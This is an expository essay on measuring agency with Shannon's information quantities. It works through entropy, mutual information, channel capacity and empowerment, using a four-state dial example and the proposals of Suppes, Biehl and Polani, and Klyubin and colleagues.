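# Measuring agency with Shannon information and entropy

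## The question, and Shannon's quantities in a small example

Agency is the capacity of a person, an animal or some other system to act, or the use of that capacity. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in terms of intentions and reasons. Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and theoretical biology have tried to measure it, and many of their proposals use quantities that the American engineer Claude Shannon defined in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. These proposals express a system's agency in bits, so a bacterium, a thermostat and a human being could in principle be compared on a single scale. It is an open question whether any such number should be called agency, and the answer depends first on what people want the number to measure.

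### What people want measured

They want several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. A being can have the capacity without exercising it. A prisoner who never leaves an unlocked cell has an option that a prisoner behind a locked door lacks, though both spend their days the same way. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, distinguishes the control that an environment would allow an agent, the control the agent believes it has, and the control it can actually exert. It also notes that the range of available actions shrinks once an agent has preferences and acts on them. A measure of open options may therefore fall just when the agent starts to pursue a goal.

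Other people mean self-direction, or whether the behaviour comes from the system itself or from outside influences. Others mean the pursuit of goals. Kanai, Morales and Rosas, who edited *Towards a Quantitative Understanding of Agency*, a special issue of the journal *Entropy*, combine several of these ideas. For them, an agent is an individual entity that can act and has goals. This notion comes from living organisms and also covers robots and virtual creatures.

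The standard view in philosophy is narrower. It explains action by intention, and intention by the agent's mental states, which fits adult humans well but bacteria badly. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti observe in *A minimalist account of agency in physics* that, in a loose sense, agency is everywhere, even in a river that wears away the rocks along its banks. They also report that the literature contains no agreed definition of agency.

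*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives an account between these extremes that several later writers use as a starting point. It holds that a system is an agent if it is a distinct individual, is the source of its own activity, and acts by its own norms, though all three conditions are stricter than they sound.

To be an individual, a system has to make itself distinct from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pile of papers form a "workplace" only because an observer finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell doesn't need one, because its own chemical reactions build and repair the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

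Being the source of one's activity was harder to define. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining the agent as whichever side of the interaction supplies the energy for the movement, but gave this up because gliding birds use the wind's energy and steer with tiny adjustments. They then considered a statistical definition, in which the agent is the side whose internal changes reliably precede and predict changes outside it, with mutual information as one possible test. Their counterexample was a diver and a person who falls off the same cliff. Only the diver acts, although the two bodies drop in much the same way apart from a split second at the edge.

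This objection bears directly on any measure in bits, but Barandiaran and colleagues allow an exception for large samples of nearly identical events, and the quantities of information theory are averages over such samples. Averages across a thousand dives and a thousand falls would reflect the muscle movements at the edge, but they cannot be used to judge a single fall. Barandiaran and colleagues' own solution is that an agent modulates its coupling with its surroundings, meaning that at certain moments it changes the conditions under which the two affect each other, as the diver does by jumping.

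The condition about norms excludes cases such as the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The tremor occurs in a distinct individual and its source lies inside the body, but nobody calls it an action, because no norm of the person's applies to it. A norm in this sense is something a system can fail to meet, so the laws of nature are not norms for planets, which cannot fail to follow them. The norm must also belong to the system, so an observer's verdict that the behaviour is useful or adequate is not enough. A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition, since its norm comes from what it needs to go on existing. A kitten warmed by its mother does not, because the mother is the source of the activity, even though the warmth serves the kitten's own needs.

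Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the conditions mentions being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient but not necessary for agency. Barzegar and colleagues object that the account still relies on notions such as action and norm, which a fully naturalistic theory ought to explain. Their own definition requires only that a system process information and model its surroundings for use in later interactions. This definition is less demanding and admits many systems. They accept that a system of four electrons could have enough structure to qualify.

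### Why anyone would count agency in bits

The three conditions sort systems into agents and non-agents, whereas a measure in bits would give each system an amount of agency. The general argument for using bits is that they require few assumptions about the system. Anything whose possible states have probabilities has an entropy, whatever it is made of. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) mention money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium as scenarios that the same formalism can treat. A number of bits can also be small without being zero, which suits anyone who thinks that a bacterium has a little agency and a chimpanzee has more.

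Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, treat information as a "universal currency" for comparing very different systems. They divided the information that a system's successive states share by the total entropy of those states. This ratio was about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum (one pendulum hung from the end of another, which can swing chaotically) and about 0.33 for a simulated running robot. They interpret the difference as a sign of agency. The results show that one can compute comparable figures for unlike systems, but they show less about agency. The robot's formula includes its actions, whose entropy goes into the denominator, and the pendulum has no actions, so the two figures don't measure quite the same quantity.

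Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, argue the case more carefully. They study the cycle of perception and action, in which an organism senses its surroundings, changes them by acting, and senses the result. They unroll this cycle in time. The state of the world at one moment sets the probabilities of the organism's next action, and the state and action together set the probabilities of the next state. A fuller version adds a memory and a sensor with a limited view. Every link in the resulting chain is a conditional probability, which is enough to apply Shannon's formulas.

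Tishby and Polani also find a counterpart to Shannon's codes. If every junction in a maze is replaced with a roundabout, each decision an organism makes there is either to stay on or to take the next exit. Any route through the maze is then a string of zeros and ones. Given the starting point, the string determines where the route ends, much as a coded message determines what the receiver reads. Joining two strings makes a longer route. The length of the shortest string from one place to another is the number of binary decisions the trip requires, which they call its decision complexity. When actions have uncertain results, an expected number of bits replaces the length of the string.

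Shannon's terms can describe the cycle, but they don't supply the goal. Tishby and Polani express the goal as a reward attached to each step, an idea they borrow from the theory of decision problems, and then ask how much information organism and environment must process to obtain a given amount of reward. They also point out that their diagram is symmetrical. It keeps its form when the organism and its surroundings are exchanged, with the organism's memory taking the place of the state of the world and vice versa. One can therefore describe the whole cycle in bits without identifying which half is the agent.

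### Shannon's quantities

Shannon was concerned with telegraphs and telephones, where a receiver has to reproduce a message that a sender has selected from a set of possible messages. The meaning of the message is irrelevant to the engineer, who needs to know only which messages were possible and how probable each was.

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty about a variable X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

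The sum runs over the values X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. A fair six-sided die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three conditions. Small changes in the probabilities must make only small changes in H. When all options are equally likely, H must increase with the number of options. And if a choice is split into stages, the entropies of the stages, each weighted by how often it occurs, must add up to the entropy of the whole choice. For example, an event with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of about 1.46 bits. A fair coin toss followed, in half the cases, by a second draw with probabilities of 2/3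 and 1/3 has the same entropy.

Shannon wrote that the proof lends his definition some plausibility, but that the real justification lies in the definition's implications. That seems a reasonable standard for measures of agency too. He also described H as a measure of "choice", which can mislead in this setting because a fair coin toss contains one bit of choice in his sense, although nobody chooses anything.

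**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

Let X be the roll of a fair die and Y be whether the roll is odd or even. Knowing Y leaves three equally likely numbers, so H(X|Y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

**Mutual information** is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

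For the die this is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit. The formula gives the same answer when X and Y are swapped, so it doesn't show which variable influenced which. If two spectators write down the result of the same coin toss, their notes share one bit, even though neither copied the other.

**Conditional mutual information** is what X and Y share once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

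Let Z be the coin toss itself. Given Z, the spectators' notes share no information, because anyone who knows how the coin fell learns nothing more about one note from the other. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If X and Y are independent tosses of two fair coins, their mutual information is 0. Now let Z be whether they match. Someone who knows Z can work out one coin from the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. This matters for action because an action's effect may be invisible until one also knows the state in which the system took it.

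Hafez and colleagues define agency using the two conditional quantities. S is the system's state, A is its action and S′ is the next state. They require H(A|S) > 0, so the state doesn't fully determine the action, and I(A;S′|S) > 0, so the action affects the next state. The third requirement is that H(S′|S,A), the uncertainty about the outcome given its causes, differs from H(S,A|S′), the uncertainty about the causes given the outcome. These requirements are precise and easy to compute. A lever that points left or right according to a fresh coin toss every minute meets all three, with its position as the state and the toss as the action. The current position doesn't determine the toss, and the toss determines the next position. The next position reveals the toss but not the previous position, so H(S′|S,A) is zero and H(S,A|S′) is not.

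**Channel capacity** is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all p(x)

Here X is the input of a channel and Y its output, and the probabilities of each output given each input stay fixed. Suppose someone reports coin tosses over a bad line that reverses one report in ten. With a fair coin, each report removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the toss. No other coin gives more, so the capacity of the line is 0.53 bits. With a two-headed coin the line carries 0 bits, but its capacity is still 0.53. Shannon's own example is the teletype machine, whose 32 symbols could carry five bits each, even if the messages sent carry less.

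Capacity and mutual information are thus one way to quantify the difference between the prisoners' options and their conduct. Capacity measures how much information could pass through a channel, and mutual information measures how much does pass under the probabilities someone puts into the formula.

### The four-state world

A very small example is enough to compare the measures that people have built from these quantities. Picture a dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. Each round begins with a disturbance that leaves the dial at a position X, with all four positions equally likely. A system then turns the dial forward by A steps, where A is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the dial comes to rest at

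Y = X + A modulo 4

"Modulo 4" means the count returns to 0 after 3, so two steps forward from position 3 lead to position 1. The desired outcome is Y = 0. Five systems operate the dial.

| System | How it acts | Actions for X = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Outcomes for X = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Share of rounds with Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | Always A = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/4 |
| Die | A at random, whatever X is | Any, equally likely | Any, equally likely | 1/4 |
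| Regulator | A = −X modulo 4 | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | All |
| Mis-set regulator | A = 1 − X modulo 4 | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | None |
| Half-random regulator | As the regulator half the time, as the die otherwise | 0, 3, 2, 1 or random | 0 or random | 5/8 |

The last figure is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8, because the system acts as the regulator in half of all rounds, and in a quarter of the other half a random turn ends at 0.

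Which of the five look like agents? The stopped machine has the same options as the others but never uses any of them. The die moves the dial a lot, but to no purpose. The regulator makes exactly the turn that cancels each disturbance, which looks like the pursuit of a goal, although a well-placed spring might do the same. The mis-set regulator is just as precise but misses the wanted outcome every time. If the wanted outcome were 1, the same machine would succeed every time. The half-random regulator succeeds more often than chance, and someone who watched it for a single round could easily mistake it for either of its two components.

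None of the five systems qualifies as an agent by the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, because whoever describes the example has drawn each system's boundary and set its target. The example is still useful for comparison, because most people will feel that some of these machines are closer to agents than others. A good measure should match that order unless there is a reason for it to differ. This report scores all five systems on each measure below.

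Two kinds of wrong score are common enough to need names. A measure has the randomness problem when it scores noise as agency, as with the coin and the lever. It has the influence problem when it scores as agency an influence that no one would call agency. For example, *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) derives m bits of control for a system whose actions only set m binary digits unrelated to what the system is trying to find out.

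## Unpredictable behaviour as a measure of agency

The simplest way to measure agency with entropy is to measure how unpredictable a system's behaviour is. People usually describe a machine as a mechanism if they can foresee everything it will do, but often talk as if it had a mind of its own if they can't. If agency amounts to this difference in predictability, the entropy of a system's behaviour measures it directly.

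### The observer who cannot predict

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats agency as a sign that an observer has failed to explain or predict something. A user whose program misbehaves may feel that a hostile intelligence is responsible, while its programmer sees a bug. Characters in a video game seem stupid once the player knows their moves. Agency in this sense depends on the observer, so a being that could predict people perfectly would see no agency in them.

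Unpredictability influences how people judge behaviour. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) had participants press P or Q a hundred times, following prompts on a screen. The prompts alternated for one group and came in random order for the other. Although the prompts dictated the keys in both groups, the random group felt they had chosen more freely, with an average rating of 3.81 against 3.41 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, participants imagined that small triangles moving around a screen were aliens. They rated freedom of choice at 3.36 for a triangle with randomly ordered moves and 2.76 for one that kept repeating the same sequence. These ratings measure what people believe about behaviour, and Ebert and Wegner regard the belief that random behaviour is freer as a mistake.

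Dice and coins are a problem for this measure because they are unpredictable, yet few people see them as agents. The LessWrong post answers by distinguishing randomness from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which an observer can't make any useful prediction, even a probabilistic one. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads half the time can make a useful prediction about it. Requiring Knightian uncertainty therefore excludes the coin, but it also makes measurement impossible, because Shannon's formula requires probabilities and the observer has none.

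Some of the post's readers also rejected the basic idea. One had written a simulated robot that hunts for food particles, and was willing to credit it with limited agency despite knowing exactly how it worked. The same reader suggested that experts call weak players robotic because their moves are predictably wrong, and that they would not say this of a player whose moves were predictably right.

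### Apparent actions

Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, give a version of the idea that does have a formula. A passive observer watches a sequence of events and has a memory, which may or may not contain a model of them. Suppose that the same observation occurs at two different times, with the observer's memory in the same state, and that something different follows each time. Nothing the observer sees or remembers accounts for the difference, so the observer suspects a hidden mechanism. Biehl and Polani call this an apparent action, and they measure the amount of it in a sequence by the conditional entropy

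H(S′|S,M)

Here S is the present observation, M is the state of the observer's memory, and S′ is the next observation.

The reasoning is that an agent must make things happen, rather than have things happen to it. If the observer can derive each event from earlier ones, they need not suppose that anyone intervened. The result depends heavily on the observer's memory. A ball thrown straight up passes most heights twice, once rising and once falling. An observer without memory therefore sees the same position lead to different next positions, and counts apparent actions. An observer who remembers the previous position can work out the ball's speed and direction, so the apparent actions disappear.

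Biehl and Polani make no claim about what causes these appearances of agency. They point out that people once wrongly attributed thunder and wind to gods, and they intend their measure to capture how such an impression arises. Using it to measure agency itself would require a further argument.

### The entropy of free choices

The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed measuring the freedom of a set of alternatives by the entropy of the proportions in which people choose them. An election in which three candidates each receive a third of the vote has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If there are two candidates and one takes three quarters of the vote, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and if there is only one party, it is 0. Suppes expected almost everyone to agree that, other things being equal, the three-way result is evidence of a freer election than the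 two-way result. He calculated 1.87 bits for the popular votes in the American presidential elections of 1860 and 1912, which both had four strong candidates or nearly so, and 0.98 bits for Lyndon Johnson's victory in 1964.

One objection is that a candidate might win 90% of the vote after an open and serious campaign. The entropy would be only 0.47 bits, although nobody had restricted the voters. Suppes saw something in this, but he thought that a free process would rarely produce such one-sided results, and that results are much easier to measure than processes. Another puzzle is that entropy reaches its maximum when all the voters vote for themselves. Suppes offered two solutions. One is to count types of candidate, so that candidates who agree on everything relevant count as a single option. The other is to follow choices over time and use the entropy rate, the average uncertainty that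 each new choice adds to a long sequence:

H = lim (1/n) H(X₁, …, Xₙ), as n grows without limit

If people vote for themselves in every election, each vote after the first is certain, and the entropy rate is 0. The rate is also 0 in a market where three sellers have equal shares but no customer ever switches. The shares have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but the sellers have no need to compete. For real purchases, Suppes found an entropy rate of 1.85 bits among eight brands of soft drink and 1.84 bits among four categories of car. The rates are almost equal despite the wider choice of drinks because many buyers stayed loyal to Coke or Pepsi.

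Suppes justified the entropy rate as a measure of freedom with a theorem about random processes. If two processes consist of repeated independent draws and have the same entropy rate, their possible histories can be matched so that corresponding events have equal probabilities. A later result extends this to many processes in which each step depends on the one before. Suppes concluded that two markets with the same entropy rate are equally free, however different they are in other respects. But the theorem also applies to processes that involve no choice, such as coin tosses. A market with three equal sellers has the same entropy rate as a fair coin if buyers switch in slightly more than a fifth of their purchases.

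In *Measuring consumer freedom*, Rommeswinkel derives an entropy index of consumers' choices from axioms such as continuity and equal treatment of all goods, and shows that a generalised form of Suppes's measure leads to the same index. The derivation supports the choice of formula if one already accepts that diverse choices indicate freedom, but it can't establish that assumption.

Suppes called uncertainty the surest sign of individual autonomy in economic and political choices. He argued that no model will ever make people fully predictable, using the example of a billiard ball on a table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. A deterministic description of the ball's path and a random one can agree so closely that no measurement of a given accuracy can distinguish them. He reasoned that if people can't predict billiard balls, they are unlikely to predict each other. He may be right, but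 the billiard ball is unpredictable too, so it also shows what he called the surest sign of autonomy.

Suppes treated autonomy as a separate ingredient of freedom and never claimed that entropy captures all of it. He put more weight on the claim that there is no freedom without uncertainty. This weaker claim makes unpredictability a necessary condition for freedom, but the four-state world casts doubt on it too.

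### Scores in the four-state world

In the four-state world, Suppes's measure is H(A), the entropy of the actions alone. The disturbances are independent from round to round, so the entropy rate has the same value. For an observer who sees the dial before and after each turn, the apparent action in the turn is H(A|X), because the two positions reveal the action. The last column of the table is for an observer who sees only where the dial comes to rest.

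| System | Entropy of the action | Entropy of the action, given X | Apparent action, seeing outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Die | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Regulator | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mis-set regulator | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-random regulator | 2 | 1.549 | 1.549 |

For any given X, the half-random regulator makes the correct turn with probability 5/8 and each of the three other turns with probability 1/8, which gives the figure of 1.549.

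H(A) gives the die and the regulator the same score, even though the regulator's actions vary because it cancels each changing disturbance and the die's actions vary by themselves. Conditioning on X separates the two but wrongly ranks the die higher. The die gets the highest possible score despite ignoring its surroundings, and the regulator ties with a machine that never moves. The measure in the last column is even worse, because it gives the stopped machine 2 bits for disturbances it did not cause.

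This is the randomness problem, and it doesn't depend on the details of the example. The entropy of an action divides exactly into two parts:

H(A) = I(A;X) + H(A|X)

The entropy of a system's actions, H(A), is the sum of the mutual information I(A;X), which the circumstances X account for, and the conditional entropy H(A|X), which they leave open. As a measure of agency, H(A) therefore combines the two, while H(A|X) includes only the conditional entropy. With n available actions, neither measure can exceed log₂ n bits. A fair n-sided die reaches that maximum on both, so no person, animal or machine with the same number of actions can score higher than the die.

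In *Freedom and Uncertainty* (1997), Suppes discusses a related paradox. Learning reduces uncertainty, so if uncertainty is freedom, learning reduces freedom. If a system began as the die and learned to act as the regulator, its H(A|X) would fall from 2 bits to 0. Suppes replies that learning doesn't always lead to certainty. An experienced gambler may learn that the best strategy is to mix moves at random, and people who study meteorology learn that they can't predict the weather months ahead. Both examples are sound, but they don't cover cases where learning does lead to certainty, as with the regulator. The gambler also randomises for a reason, to keep opponents from exploiting a pattern, yet a die that produced the same mixture would have the same entropy.

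### The problem of luck

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about free will. Some hold that a free choice must be undetermined, so that the person could have chosen differently under exactly the same conditions. The usual objection, known as the problem of luck, is that indeterminism in human decision-making introduces a kind of randomness that undermines freedom, as Carstensen explains in a thesis on free will.

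Suppose a woman finds a wallet, and her reasons, her character and every thought she has had so far leave it open whether she will return it. If she returns it, nothing about her explains why she did so rather than keep it, because everything about her up to that moment would have been the same either way. So the choice isn't hers just because it was undetermined. Philosophers who believe in undetermined free choices can accept this. They add that the choice must also be non-random in some suitable sense, but that sense is hard to specify.

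The objection is especially damaging to H(A|X). If X includes the woman's reasons and character as well as her circumstances, H(A|X) measures only what these leave unexplained, the part of the choice that seems to be luck. A more complete description of her therefore makes the measure worse. If her honesty left her only one option, she would score 0, although many people would regard returning the wallet as entirely her own act.

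If X were restricted to outside circumstances, the remaining entropy would come from within the system. It would still include randomness like the die's, which a measure of self-determination would have to subtract somehow.

### Attempts to exclude noise

Biehl and Polani add a second test, which they call apparent goal-directedness. They assume that an agent's strategy leaves a pattern in the record of its behaviour, and they measure the pattern by how much a standard compression program shortens the record. A speck of dust jostled by molecules shows apparent actions but almost no pattern. A thrown ball has a very regular path but, for an observer with a memory, no apparent actions. A thief guessing the combination of a safe passes both tests. Each attempt starts from the same position but continues differently, which counts as apparent action, and the thief never tries a combination twice,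 which is a pattern.

In the four-state world, a record of outcomes takes 2 bits per round before compression. A perfect compressor would save all 2 bits for the regulator and the mis-set regulator, 0.451 bits for the half-random regulator, and nothing for the die or the stopped machine. For an observer who sees only outcomes, only the half-random regulator passes both tests, though the regulator could also pass if it became less reliable. The saving and the apparent action add up to 2 bits in every case, because a compressor can save only what is predictable. In general, a system can score highly on both only if the observer remembers less than the compressor can use, as seems to happen with the thief.

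Together, the two tests also fail to exclude loaded coins. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is partly unpredictable and partly compressible, so it passes. One way to exclude it is to measure predictive information, the mutual information between a process's past and its future. This is zero for any coin, even a loaded one, if the observer already knows the probabilities, because earlier tosses then give no information about later ones. The next table compares four everyday processes. The weather is a simple model in which wet and dry days are equally common and each day has a three-in-four chance of matching the day before. The clock has only an hour hand, which moves once an hour.

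| Process | Unpredictable bits per step | Bits per step that compression saves | Bits the past carries about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded coin | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Weather | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Predictive information rules out both coins as agents, but not the clock or the weather. A clock that also showed the minutes would have 720 positions and score 9.49 bits, so a clock with a finer dial would count as having more agency. All five systems in the four-state world score 0 on their outcomes. Most of them carry nothing over from one round to the next, and the two reliable regulators produce the same outcome every time, so there is no uncertainty that knowing the past could reduce.

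A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong suggested a different fix, which is to count the bits that a person adds to one's model of the world. A fair coin adds very few because its probabilities describe it completely, while an old friend adds many, even if the friend has become easy to predict. This measure handles noise better than entropy does, and it doesn't give agents lower scores just because someone understands them. However, the commenter noted that shared language and rational habits make people easier to describe, so the measure would give people lower scores for being rational.

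The measure also counts detail that has nothing to do with action. A simple clock adds little, but the weather needs an elaborate model, and a printed table of a million random digits adds about 3.3 million bits. A fixed rule for turning the four-state dial assigns one action to each position. There are 256 such rules, so an eight-bit code can identify any of them. With that code, the regulator scores the same as the stopped machine. A code with shorter descriptions for simpler rules would give them different scores, but it would also give the regulator fewer bits than a rule that assigned the actions arbitrarily.

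### Complexity that grows with time

A standard mathematical measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given record. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million fair coin tosses almost always needs a program of nearly a million bits. Using Kolmogorov complexity to measure agency would therefore rule out a clock, because its behaviour is regular, but not a coin, because its tosses are random.

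Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reports a definition that requires the complexity of an agent's history to grow linearly with time. Such an agent would constantly generate new information, and nobody could have predicted its history. The die meets this condition, at 2 bits per round. The regulator's actions meet it too, but only because they mirror random disturbances. Given a record of the disturbances, one short rule and the number of rounds are enough to reproduce everything the regulator did, while the die's history still takes 2 bits per round. In the long run, this gives the same ranking as entropy.

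Kapelko credits the definition to Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), which also applies it to deterministic systems whose future nobody can work out faster than by running them step by step. The starting state fixes everything that follows, so the conditional entropy of the future is 0, but Azadi claims that the complexity of the history still grows at least in proportion to time. This can't be right for a system that follows a fixed, computable rule, because a program can contain the rule, apply it to the starting state, and stop after t steps. Only the number t gets longer, and it takes about log₂ t bits to write, or 20 bits for a million steps. The program stays short even if it takes a very long time to run. Linear growth therefore needs a continuing supply of randomness, either inside the system or from its surroundings.

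Azadi also makes an argument from undecidability that doesn't depend on how fast complexity grows. A system that can carry out any computation can be set up to reach a certain state only if some chosen program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can answer every question about what the system will eventually do. This unpredictability doesn't come from noise. But it is a yes-or-no property rather than a number of bits, and an ordinary computer with unlimited memory would have it.

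Kapelko sees a tension between unpredictability and the pursuit of goals. An ideal optimiser is predictable because it always takes the best action, so a definition of agency that requires unpredictability would exclude it. Kapelko responds by identifying the agent with its accumulated experience, so that an observer would need all of that experience to predict it. This makes prediction harder in practice, but a machine that stored years of coin tosses and acted on them would be just as hard to predict.

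Kapelko's own definition goes beyond complexity by balancing curiosity, which drives an agent towards situations it predicts badly, against empowerment, which favours situations where the agent has many options, each with a predictable result. Kapelko concedes that the definition has rather weak formal grounds. Still, empowerment addresses whether an action reliably affects what happens next, which the entropy of behaviour doesn't measure.

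## How much a system could influence: empowerment

Empowerment measures how well prepared a system is for whatever it may later need to do, by expressing in bits the range of things it could bring about. Salge and colleagues introduce the idea by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. A corkscrew widens the range of things its owner could do, as money, health and freedom do. Empowerment concerns the effects of possible actions, while the entropy of behaviour concerns the actions a system takes, so a system can have high empowerment without doing anything.

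### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. They treated a system and its surroundings as a communication channel, with the system's actions as the input and what it later senses as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

𝔈 = max I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁), taken over all p(aₜ)

Here Aₜ is the action at time t and Sₜ₊₁ is the sensor reading one step later. The system's body and surroundings determine the probability of each sensor reading given each action.

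A system gains empowerment only from effects it can both cause and sense. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a grid that has a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, the box makes no difference, and every square has the same empowerment. If the agent can also sense the box, squares near it have higher empowerment, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. The agent affects the world no more than before, but it can tell more of the results apart. An immovable box lowers the empowerment of nearby squares because it blocks the way, whether or not the agent can sense it.

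Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted the measure to be local, universal and task-independent. It is local because the calculation needs only the probable results of the system's own next actions, which the system could ideally learn for itself. It is universal because the same formula applies to any body in any surroundings, so an animal that evolved a new sensor would still have a comparable score. It is task-independent because the formula contains no goal or reward. The formula does have these properties, but anyone who applies it must still choose which sensors to include and how far ahead to look, and both choices can change the result a great deal.

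The definition takes its probabilities from interventions, in which someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what the system would have done, and records what follows. Without interventions, a correlation could be mistaken for influence. A man who takes his umbrella whenever the forecast is bad will often see rain later in the day, but he doesn't make it rain. Observations alone are enough only if one can rule out a common cause, such as the forecast, and any influence of the sensor on the action.

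The regulator in the four-state world can lead to the opposite error. Its outcome is always 0, so its actions and outcomes share no information, and someone who saw only the recorded actions and outcomes might conclude that turning the dial does nothing. Forcing the regulator to make a different turn would show that turning the dial changes the outcome.

The maximum in the formula goes further by replacing the system's usual mix of actions with whichever mix would carry the most information. Salge and colleagues state that the calculation assumes a controller that is free to act. Even an agent that seeks high empowerment would not normally choose its actions with the probabilities that achieve the maximum.

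### Counting reachable states

In a world without chance, each action has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is 0 and the mutual information equals H(S). This is largest when all the reachable results are equally likely, and empowerment becomes

𝔈 = log₂ (number of distinguishable states within reach)

A single action often reveals little about a situation, so most applications use n-step empowerment, which treats a sequence of n actions as one long action and reads the sensors at the end. The original demonstration placed an agent in a 10-by-10 maze of squares. The agent could move north, south, east or west, or stay where it was, and it sensed only its own position. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but many of them end on the same square. The least empowered squares scored 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares), and the most empowered scored 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares). Without any walls,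 the agent could reach 61 squares, for 5.93 bits.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also found that squares with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covered only the next five steps. Salge and colleagues warn that this relationship can't hold everywhere, because the calculation leaves out anything beyond its horizon. They add that nobody has worked out in general when it does hold.

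The choice of n can make the result meaningless. With one step, an agent in the middle of a closet three squares wide scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a hundred steps, the agent in the maze can get from any square to any other, so every position scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Positions also score the same if the agent's sensors include a record of all its past actions, because it can then distinguish every sequence of actions, and each position scores the logarithm of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings who know everything and can do anything would find no position better than another. The dependence on n is awkward for a measure of agency, because a prisoner may have as many bits as a free person over one second but far fewer over a year, and the theory doesn't specify which period to use.

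These calculations also assume that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it starts. A person walking through a crowd instead adjusts each step to what they learned from the last one. Salge and colleagues report an example by Capdepuy in which such feedback increases empowerment. Computing empowerment with feedback requires directed information, which counts only the influence of earlier steps on later ones.

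### Taking out the noise

When chance plays a part, the number of reachable states overstates a system's control. The definition corrects for this because mutual information is a difference:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the variety of what the system senses, and H(S|A) is the variety that remains once the action is known. If a lamp flickers on and off at random regardless of the switch, H(S) and H(S|A) are both 1 bit, so a person at the switch has an empowerment of 0. If the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, the empowerment is 0.53 bits, as with the bad line that reversed one report in ten. Subtracting H(S|A) prevents the error that gave the stopped machine 2 bits of apparent action for disturbances it hadn't caused.

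*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states that an agent can bring about. That number is about 1.4 for the unreliable switch, two for a switch that always works, and one for a disconnected switch.

With noise, it is no longer obvious which probabilities for the actions give the maximum. The usual way to find them is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a first guess step by step:

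1. Give every action a starting probability p(a) above zero, for instance the same one for all.
2. For each action, measure how much its results stand out from the results of the whole mixture: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], where p(s) is the probability of s under the current mixture.
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the new values so that they add up to 1.
4. Recompute d(a) for the new mixture. The average Σ p(a) d(a) is the current estimate of the capacity. Repeat until it barely changes.

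Suppose one button on a panel of 100 lights a lamp and the other 99 do nothing. Someone who presses buttons at random lights the lamp once in a hundred tries on average, and the mutual information between button and lamp is only about 0.08 bits (0.056 in natural units, or nats). In the first round of the algorithm, the working button has d = log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and each dead button has about 0.01. Multiplying each button's probability by 2 to the power d makes the working button as probable as all the dead ones together. The estimate is then 1 bit (0.69 nats), and further rounds don't change it. A noisier channel would need more rounds.

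The example also shows why empowerment uses a maximum. The panel gives its user the same choice between light and darkness as an ordinary switch, so the 98 superfluous buttons shouldn't lower its score. They would lower it greatly if the score were the mutual information under random choice.

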